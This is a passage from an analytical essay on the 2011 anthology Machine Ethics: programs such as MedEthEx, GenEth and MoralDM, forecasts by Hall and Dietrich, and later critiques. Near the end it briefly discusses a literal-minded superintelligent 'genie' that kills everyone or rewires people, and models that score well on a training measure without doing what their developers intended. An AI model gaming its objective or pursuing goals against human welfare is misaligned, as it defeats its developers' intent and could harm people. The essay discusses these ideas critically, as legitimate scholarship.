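Anderson and colleagues chose this technique partly because fixed weights for the duties cannot produce the same answers, as the training cases show. Let h, g and a be the weights for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4h + 4g. The chemotherapy case requires 2h + 2g > 2a, or h + g > a. Together they imply 3a > 4a, which is impossible if autonomy has any positive weight. This result depends on the scale, though, because weights would work if accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 6 instead of 2. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit have since returned to reasons of varying weight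 in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, combining them with machine learning and argumentation theory.

Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases. The learned rule gave the accepted answer in all 14 that the program had not seen. This was an easier test than it sounds, because in eight of the 14 the refusal is fully autonomous, so the clause from the antibiotic case decides them, and in another five some harm is at stake, as in the chemotherapy case. The accepted answers came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views the team took to reflect a general consensus.

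The Andersons reused the rule in EthEl, a system that reminds patients to take their medication and decides when to tell an overseer, probably a doctor, that a patient has refused. Notifying the overseer replaces the option of trying again. The overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how many hours it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to disappear. The scores change as the hours pass, until the rule favours reminding the patient or notifying the overseer. MedEthEx only gives advice, but EthEl acts on its own calculation, so the Andersons count it as an explicit ethical agent within its narrow domain.

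### GenEth and the ethical Turing test

MedEthEx could learn how to balance duties, but people had already chosen the duties and the scale. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, extend the learning to both through a dialogue with ethicists. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe in detail a later program of the same name, which starts with no ethical features. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter and indicates the better action. The program infers a duty to maximise a feature if the better action has more of it, and a duty to minimise the feature if that action has less.

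If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program flags the contradiction to the ethicist, who must then find a feature that only one of the cases has or use a finer scale.

One example concerns a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the ethicist says the car should not interfere. In another, the driver is speeding to a hospital, which adds two features, the speed limit and imminent harm to people. A later case, with a bale of hay in the road and a vehicle close behind, requires a wider scale for harm. GenEth used six cases to learn a rule with five alternative clauses. One clause makes an action preferable if it does better at staying in lane, and another makes it preferable if it does better at preventing imminent harm.

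These clauses can conflict. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian. Taking control and holding the lane satisfies the lane clause, while leaving the driver alone satisfies the harm clause, so the rule makes each action preferable to the other. The MedEthEx rule has the same problem. If one action prevents severe harm and the other brings a large benefit, with autonomy equal, the differences are (4, −4, 0) one way and (−4, 4, 0) the other, and each satisfies a clause. This conflict never arose in the 18 cases because trying again was never worse than accepting on harm or benefit. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover every interaction and expect further cases to refine the rule. But the main reason for giving a machine principles was that they would carry over to situations nobody had anticipated, and the rule gives contradictory answers in a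 fairly ordinary one.

The Andersons evaluated GenEth by adapting the comparative moral Turing test, which Colin Allen and two colleagues had published in 2000. In Allen's test, an evaluator reads pairs of descriptions, one of a human's conduct and one of a machine's. The machine fails if the evaluator picks it as the less moral of the two significantly more often than the human. The Andersons considered typical human conduct too low a standard, so they compared the machine's choices with those of ethicists.

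Five ethicists, one of whom worked on the GenEth project, answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on each question. But about 60% of the questions were cases from which GenEth had learned its rules. The project's own ethicist agreed with it every time, while the other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

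The ethicists disagreed most about treatment refusals, though MedEthEx was built on the assumption that ethicists agree about that dilemma. Anderson and Anderson point out that people are less likely to let machines act alone in such a sensitive area, and they take the clearer agreement on the other three dilemmas as a good sign. The test supports their claim that ethicists largely agree about simple cases, but it gives little evidence of how the rules handle unfamiliar ones.

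### Comparing cases without a general rule

McLaren's programs leave the decision to a person. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a program that compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. In one, Victor, a young lawyer, wonders whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of transaction she needs. In the other, Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers that the star player is three months over the age limit.

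Truth-Teller first matches the reasons in the two cases. It treats the right of Victor's client to know about his inexperience and the right of Terry's opponents to a game played by the rules as reasons of fairness. It then adjusts the strength of each reason. Fairness counts for more in Victor's case because clients place special trust in lawyers. But Terry could set an example of honesty for children, and his reasons for telling the truth are unselfish, whereas Victor might hope to win goodwill. The program then selects the most relevant points and writes a short comparison.

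Five professional ethicists graded 20 of Truth-Teller's comparisons of randomly selected pairs of cases, along with two comparisons written by people. The graders knew that people had written some of the texts, but not which ones. On a scale of 1 to 10, Truth-Teller averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. The human texts averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8. Two of the program's comparisons scored higher than the weaker human text on all three measures. With only two human texts, about different pairs of cases, the test gives at best a rough idea of the gap. Several graders also complained that the program's comparisons never raised "what if" questions.

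McLaren's second program, SIROCCO, deals with professional engineering ethics. Given a new case in a formal notation, it searches a database of solved cases and predicts which earlier cases and principles are relevant, so a person can build an argument from them. It retrieved relevant material but did less well than an ethical review board given the same task. The Andersons think McLaren gives up too early on programs that make ethical decisions, since a program that decides consistently with earlier cases could be useful even if ethics as a whole is hard to define.

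Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone needs general principles for moral reasoning. Generalists stress rules and principles, while particularists stress individual cases. In *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics*, Guarini (2011) uses neural networks to study this dispute, mainly to understand how humans reason and secondarily to build better machines. In earlier work he had trained a simple recurrent network on examples of killing and allowing to die, with various motives and consequences, each of which he labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The network then gave plausible answers about various new cases, although nobody had programmed a principle into it.

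That is some support for particularism, though plausibility is a looser standard than agreement with independent judges. Guarini concluded that such networks could not fully account for moral reasoning. People also revise what they have learned, often by comparing two similar cases and asking what difference between them could matter, and this seems to require principles. A designer who builds a machine that cannot question its early training assumes that the training was perfect. Such a network also cannot explain its verdicts, so it would fail the Andersons' requirement that an ethical machine justify what it does.

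### MoralDM and ordinary moral judgement

Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, built a program called MoralDM to model how people make moral judgments rather than how they should. Their main example is a convoy taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision Making* (2011), the chapter in the book, reports that 63% of participants in the original psychological experiment did not divert the convoy. Psychologists explain this kind of answer by "sacred values", such as human life, which people refuse to trade off and which make them less sensitive to numbers.

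MoralDM translates a simplified English version of the story into logic and gives diverting the convoy a value of 900 and doing nothing a value of −900. Because diverting the convoy would cause deaths, the program detects a sacred value, lowers its sensitivity to quantity and treats the two numbers as close. It then chooses to do nothing, since that option does not violate the sacred value. (Under the formula in the 2008 paper, 900 and −900 would not count as close at any setting, so the program presumably compares them in some other way.) A second module looks for similar problems that the program has already solved and suggests the answer it reached in those. If the two modules give different answers, the program uses the first module's.

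In the first test, MoralDM matched the participants' usual choice in all eight scenarios, which came from two published studies. But Dehghani and colleagues had picked scenarios in which people choose the option with the lower total benefit, so a program that always chose that option would also have scored eight out of eight. The second test used all 12 scenarios from one of the studies, and MoralDM matched people in 11. The rules alone matched people in eight, and the analogies alone in 11. The language system could not translate eight of the 12 scenarios, so the researchers encoded those by hand.

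In a third experiment, the analogy module gave more correct answers as its library of solved cases grew. Most of the improvement came from answering more often, since the share of wrong answers did not fall (it went from 18% to 25%, not a significant change). These results support MoralDM as a model of human psychology, but they justify letting it make moral decisions only if the majority in the experiment was right. In the food convoy case, for example, it would let 1,000 people die to avoid causing the deaths of 100.

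### Whose judgements should a machine learn?

The Andersons rely on ethicists because they do not expect ordinary people to be the best judges of ethical dilemmas. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim objected that ethicists' intuitions are not a sound basis either. Experiments have found that morally irrelevant details sway people's intuitions, and Hooker and Kim argue that professionals do no better, though they concede that their evidence on ethicists is about whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs. They also argue that a machine may face cases on which ethicists disagree, and that it must still choose, since doing nothing is also a choice.

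Hooker and Kim quote the answer already given in the 2011 chapter, that there is "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical ...". For disputed cases, Anderson and Anderson keep to their rule that machines should not act alone. They add that GenEth can at least show whether the ethicists disagree about which features matter, how strongly they are present or how much weight they have. The rule works for a hospital that can decide what to delegate, but it is less useful for a car that meets a disputed case at speed. Although the GenEth test did find agreement among ethicists, that agreement cannot show that they are right.

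Hooker and Kim's other objection is weaker. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to please 10,000 shareholders, and argue that the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the benefit. They assume that the program adds up the scores, but in the MedEthEx rule a large enough difference in autonomy decides the outcome, however much benefit is on the other side.

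Hooker and Kim base their own proposal on Kant. An action is acceptable only if the agent can rationally believe that the reasons for it would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Stealing a watch from a shop because one can get away with it fails this test, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did that. Hooker and Kim express the test in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, and add a principle of autonomy that forbids interfering with other people's plans of action. Under this principle, telling a doctor that a patient has refused a pill violates nobody's autonomy unless it stops the patient from doing something, whereas the Andersons had scored it as a violation. The method doesn't rely on intuitions about cases, but a human programmer still has to identify the reasons behind each action and judge what would happen if everyone acted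 on them.

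## The book's forecasts, its reception and its place in the field

The last four of the book's 31 chapters are about what ethical machines might one day do for people or in their place. Tests on a handful of cases cannot settle these forecasts, but later work is relevant to some of them and also shows how other writers have used the book.

### Machines that help people think about ethics

Helen Seville and Debora Field propose an Ethical Decision Assistant that anyone could use through the web. As Anderson and Anderson summarise the chapter, the assistant would point out the short-term and long-term consequences of acting and of not acting, and would stress consistency. It would also use virtual reality to let people "experience" the results of a choice beforehand, making them less likely to give in to weakness of will. Seville and Field think a person's own values will and should play a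 part in personal dilemmas, which limits how far a computer can help. But they think an AI could in principle make better public policy decisions than people, because it can check for consistency and consider the experiences of everyone affected.

Researchers could test the personal assistant by giving it to half of a group of people facing similar decisions and later asking everyone which consequences they had overlooked. The claim about policy is harder to test because two perfectly consistent policies can burden different people, and an impartial system has to decide how much each person's experience counts. The prediction about access has largely come true, since anyone with a chatbot can now ask it for moral advice. That does not show that the advice improves anyone's judgement, which *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) still examined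 as a possibility eleven years after the book.

In *How Machines Might Help Us Achieve Breakthroughs in Ethical Theory* (2011), Susan Anderson hopes machine ethics will do much more than calm public fears, which she says is the main reason AI researchers care about it. She thinks it could also lead to universally accepted ethical principles, without which she sees no hope of ending the bloodshed in the news. She adds that interacting with ethical machines might inspire people to behave better. She traces much of people's bad behaviour to five tendencies, including getting carried away by emotion, thinking only of their own desires, and adopting the values of those around them without reflection.

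Her best evidence is the rule that MedEthEx learned about patients who refuse treatment. In their 2009 magazine article *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson wrote that the rule was implicit in ethicists' verdicts but that they believed nobody had stated it before. They offered it as evidence that machine learning can discover new and useful principles. The result is real but small, because the ethicists already agreed about the cases and the rule did not settle any dispute. To support the forecast, a machine would have to find a principle that brings disagreeing ethicists into agreement. Anderson and Anderson thought that describing a dilemma by its features might be enough to do this. The later GenEth test gives this idea little support, since the ethicists disagreed most about treatment refusals, which MedEthEx had already analysed in this way.

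The hope that machines will inspire people needs evidence about behaviour, and there is some reason to doubt it. Some philosophers hold that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on how the person making it has lived. If so, a machine that has never had anything to lose by being honest could explain honesty well and still be a poor role model.

### Machines that are better than people

J. Storrs Hall contributed two chapters. The first, *Ethics for Machines* (2011), opens with the same words as his 2000 essay of that title. In the essay, he compares moral codes to languages. People are born with a capacity to learn a code, and codes differ between cultures within limits the brain sets. A code makes people act against their apparent self-interest and common sense, and societies whose codes happen to work well tend to grow and spread. Over generations, codes therefore come to account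 for long-term effects that no individual understands, which is why Hall writes that "the codes are smarter than the people are".

Hall expected machines to become more intelligent than humans, and he thought special instructions to protect people would then be useless because the machines would find the loopholes. They would need an ethics that was as valuable to them as to people. Machines left to themselves might eventually evolve one, but only after many societies of AIs had wasted their time fighting each other and died out, so he preferred to build in a conscience from the start. He concluded that if people can create machines that are morally superior to themselves, they have a duty to do so, because such machines would take better care of everything people value.

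Hall's theory supports this conclusion less than he supposes. He says evolution favours moral codes that make a society numerous, enviable and powerful, and he gives slavery as an example of how a workable code can treat people unequally. A society of machines could therefore prosper under a code that gave humans no protection. Soon after the essay appeared, Peter Voss objected in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'* that Hall confused describing morality with prescribing it and never justified the dynamism of the group as a goal.

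The second chapter is "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines". Hall had already discussed such machines in a 2006 lecture, also titled *Ethics for Machines*. He said that the AI of the day was skill programmed by humans and that the programmer was the responsible agent, whereas a true AI would have its own motive to improve its ideas. He thought it reasonable to expect that in 50 years AIs would be "essentially the only really moral creatures" and that people would learn their morals from them. *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, bases this forecast on the claim that people have become better because they have become smarter, and that AIs will continue the trend.

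Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, dispute the link between intelligence and goodness. Hall had pointed out that among humans criminality falls as IQ rises. They reply that this may be due to human brains and societies, and tells us little about a machine whose intelligence consists in achieving its goals, whatever they are. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the general claim, the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The thesis is about what is possible, so Hall could accept it and still predict that most intelligent machines will be good. His prediction would gain support if increasingly capable systems behaved better without being trained to. Better behaviour in commercial models is weak evidence, since their developers work hard to produce it.

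Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, wants the machines to replace people altogether. His argument in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, his own version of the book's last chapter, has four steps:

1. People have a moral duty to become more moral. They do so by realising that others matter as they themselves do, which Dietrich calls the Copernican turn.
2. Evolution limits how far they can go. It gave them strong preferences for kin, for their own group and for mating, and he traces child abuse, racism and rape to these.
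3. Machines without that evolutionary past could complete the turn at once, if they had human-level intelligence and sympathy.
4. People should therefore build such machines and then bring about their own extinction.

Dietrich thought that human-level machines were many decades or even centuries away, a forecast that already looks too slow. His argument has worse problems, since its second step needs a fixed limit, but he also describes societies that came to reject slavery and discrimination with no change in their genes. In *After The Humans Are Gone*, the version published in the magazine Philosophy Now, he says that if the evolutionary theory is correct, moral education will either fail or require draconian measures. A steady fall in these crimes under ordinary laws would be evidence against his argument.

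In the third step, Dietrich assumes that a machine with human-level intelligence will be conscious, because humans are intelligent machines and are conscious. This doesn't follow, since one kind of intelligent machine may have a property that another lacks. He also didn't foresee that developers would train machines on human writing, which contains much of the behaviour he wanted to leave behind.

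The fourth step would not follow even if the first three were sound. A being can be morally worse than another and still matter, and the Copernican turn means recognising that others matter. Dietrich himself says that the superior machines would not kill us. They would presumably also see our extinction as a loss.

### Whether the book defined a canon

Cory Siler, who reviewed the book for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, called it "a thought-provoking introduction to the field of machine ethics" and recommended it to students and to researchers from outside the field. The publisher quotes this among its endorsements and counts 251 works that cite the book. People have certainly used the book, but it established the field's authors and questions only if later writers used this selection and not just some of the same articles.

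According to the LessWrong post *Hall Ethics for Self-Improving Machines 2011*, most of the chapters in *Machine Ethics* had appeared before, whereas most of those in *Robot Ethics*, then a forthcoming MIT Press collection, had not. *Machine Ethics* was also not the first book on the subject. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had published *Moral Machines* in 2009, and Hall, in Foresight Institute's *First machine ethics book*, insisted that his *Beyond AI* had come first.

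Wallach and Allen, who both contributed to the anthology, also wrote *Moral Machines*, which develops a single framework instead of collecting rival ones. They stressed research on emotions in ethical decisions and on robots with a human cognitive architecture. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews concentrated on the book's framework because early frameworks can strongly influence later work, and cited Asimov's laws as a warning. At the Carnegie Council, Wallach called *Moral Machines* an early attempt to map the field and described Moor's terms for kinds of ethical agent as "well-entrenched" in conversations about AI.

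Moor's terms are the clearest case of lasting influence, but they come from his 2006 article. In *Computational Machine Ethics* (2025), a survey of methods for building ethical machines, Zhong, Song and colleagues explain his kinds of agent with his own examples, the camel jockeys and the chess program, and say they mainly cover explicit ethical agents. Their reference list includes other work by several contributors to the 2011 book, but not the book itself or *Moral Machines*.

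| Contributors to the book | Work in the 2025 survey's reference list |
| --- | --- |
| Moor | Article in the 2006 special issue |
| Guarini | Article in the 2006 special issue |
| McLaren | Article in the 2006 special issue, and papers on his programs |
| Anderson and Anderson | Papers of 2005 to 2008, and later ones with other researchers |
| Allen, Wallach and Smit | A 2005 article on artificial morality |
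| Pereira and Saptawijaya | Articles of 2009 and 2012 |
| Bringsjord | Papers of 2012 to 2019 with other researchers |
| Clarke, Dehghani, Dietrich, Floridi, Gips, Grau, Hall, Johnson, McDermott, Powers, Sullins, Torrance, Turkle, Whitby | None |

The technical survey includes most of the people who built programs but omits the philosophers of moral agency. A survey of that kind was likely to leave them out, so their absence does not show that other philosophers have forgotten them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* still has separate sections on machine ethics and artificial moral agency, alongside newer concerns such as opacity and bias.

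Some design proposals have disappeared too. Zhong and colleagues cite several later implementations of machines that apply Kant's test, but not Powers. Asimov's laws have done better than the book's two chapters against them would suggest. In an experiment included in the survey, Vanderelst and Winfield had a small humanoid robot play a human who walked towards safe or dangerous places, while a second robot had to follow the laws. The second robot followed the laws successfully, even when obedience conflicted with safety. But the experimenters had decided in advance which places were dangerous, so the result does not resolve Clarke's complaint that the laws leave harm undefined.

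The survey also sorts methods into "top-down" ones, which start from principles, "bottom-up" ones, which learn from examples, and hybrids. These terms come from the title of the 2005 article by Allen, Smit and Wallach. The survey cites McLaren's 2006 article, which also predates the book, on the field's open problems and says that many remain, including the difficulty of connecting abstract rules with particular situations.

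Other writers cite the book itself. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, cites Susan Anderson's "Machine Metaethics" from it. Muehlhauser and Helm cite the editors' remark that programming a machine leaves no room for vagueness. Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* cites the chapters by Hall and Dietrich on the good that machines with the right values might do, and those by McLaren and Gips on how imprecise most value systems are. Writers on superintelligence have thus read the book's forecasts, while engineers use the earlier articles on design.

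In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) cite Moor, the Andersons, McDermott, Hall, and Allen, Wallach and Smit among the writers on machine ethics, but propose a different approach. The cited texts by these writers date from 2006 to 2008.

### Objections to the project

Several critics thought that researchers in machine ethics had focused on the wrong machines. In *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) observed that work in the field typically assumes machines that are less capable than people, that people design step by step, and that operate in a human society. They accepted that these assumptions suit the near future well, but argued that they need not hold for machines with human or greater abilities.

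Muehlhauser and Helm show what might then go wrong by imagining a genie that will enforce, throughout the universe and for ever, whatever moral theory people give it. The genie has enormous power and takes every instruction literally. If told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience. It might minimise suffering by painlessly killing everyone, and it could satisfy human desires by rewiring people to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Rules such as those of Powers's Kantian machine would fail when they conflicted or did not cover a case. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest looking instead to ideal preference theories, which are roughly about what people would want if they were better informed and more rational.

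Susan Anderson can answer that her machines work in limited domains and do not act alone where ethicists disagree, so a mistake in a medication reminder would have limited effects. That is a fair defence of EthEl, but not of her hope for universal principles. The assumption that the genie would take requests literally is also less convincing now that language models handle vague requests well. But developers still train models to score well on an exact measure, and a model can do that without doing what the developers intended.

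Yampolskiy and Fox want to replace machine ethics with safety engineering for AI. They challenge researchers to build systems with "human-friendly values that they provably retain", even while the systems repeatedly improve themselves. The Andersons' programs lack such a guarantee, and a learned rule is of little use if the machine can rewrite it. Ethics is still necessary, though, because someone has to decide which values are human-friendly, and a machine could provably retain bad ones.

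In 2019 Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued that the motives for building artificial moral agents "do not withstand closer inspection" and that machine ethicists needed better ones. Some of the book's reasons are vulnerable to this criticism. The reminder robot mainly needed a better script, and a wish to understand ethics justifies a program in a laboratory but not a product in a care home. Defenders of such machines reply that people should ask which sort of machine is appropriate, in what setting and for what purpose, rather than argue for or against them in general. This is sensible, but it concedes a good deal, because each product then needs its own justification. The book's best reason for building moral machines remains Allen, Wallach and Smit's argument that designers can't foresee everything a complex system will do.

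David Gunkel also complained that the literature had concentrated on machines as moral agents and neglected them as moral patients. In 2012 he, Bryson and Torrance edited *The Machine Question*, the proceedings of a symposium on AI, ethics and moral responsibility. The 2011 book had given machines as moral patients some attention. Torrance had written about their moral status, and Hall had asked whether it would be murder to turn off a computer that wrote poetry and held convincing conversations, and whether it would be cruel to beat a robot as devoted as a dog.

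Hall also applied a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. A world where everyone has robot servants looks less attractive to a chooser who might be one of the robots. Hall concluded that Rawls's model seems to forbid giving a sense of right and wrong to a robot that mows lawns without feeling anything, because the robot would then be one of the beings a chooser might become. Still, Gunkel's complaint is fair for most of the book's programs, because their builders score harm to patients, drivers and refugees but leave out harm to the machine.

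### Language models

MedEthEx learned from four cases that people had scored by hand. Researchers who teach language models to make moral judgements use far larger collections. One, covered in the survey by Zhong and colleagues, contains a community's verdicts on 32,000 real-life anecdotes. The best-known model for moral judgement in the survey is Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021. They compared its accuracy with that of GPT-3, a general language model, and its answers with the judgements of people they paid online. They also tested it on a benchmark of written situations about commonsense morality, duties, justice, virtues and well-being. Other researchers later used the same benchmark in a broad evaluation of ChatGPT.

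One question in this work is whose judgements a machine should learn. The Andersons chose ethicists, while Delphi's makers compared its judgements with those of the general public. Most of the examples are in English and were judged by people from English-speaking backgrounds, so even a very large collection may represent a narrow range of opinion. The Andersons have since worked with two other researchers on combining ethical principles with public opinion.

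The newer, bottom-up methods have been tested more often. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the bottom-up papers they examined included an evaluation, while nearly half of the top-down papers had none. The tests are hard to compare because researchers use different problems and standards. Zhong and colleagues still prefer to base ethically sensitive decisions on explicit principles, with data used as a supplement or a last resort. They cite the controversy that followed Delphi and the greater transparency of top-down methods. These concerns are reasonable, but they do not show that explicit principles would give better answers.

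Virtue ethics has also returned. Susan Anderson set it aside because she cared only about a machine's actions, but *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) proposes a virtue-based framework for artificial moral cognition. Zhong and colleagues still found few systems of this kind. Their builders use learning from examples about as often as explicit rules, perhaps because virtues are so hard to define.

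Language models have the most difficulty meeting the Andersons' demand that a machine justify its behaviour by a principle. When MedEthEx advises a doctor to try again, the doctor can read the clause of its rule that produced the advice. A language model can also generate a principle, often in more fluent prose, but that text comes from the same opaque process as the verdict and may have little to do with how the model reached it. A tester can partly check this by changing details that the stated principle treats as irrelevant. If the stated principle is that only the patient's understanding matters, but the model's answer changes when the patient's name or religion changes, the principle did not determine the answer.
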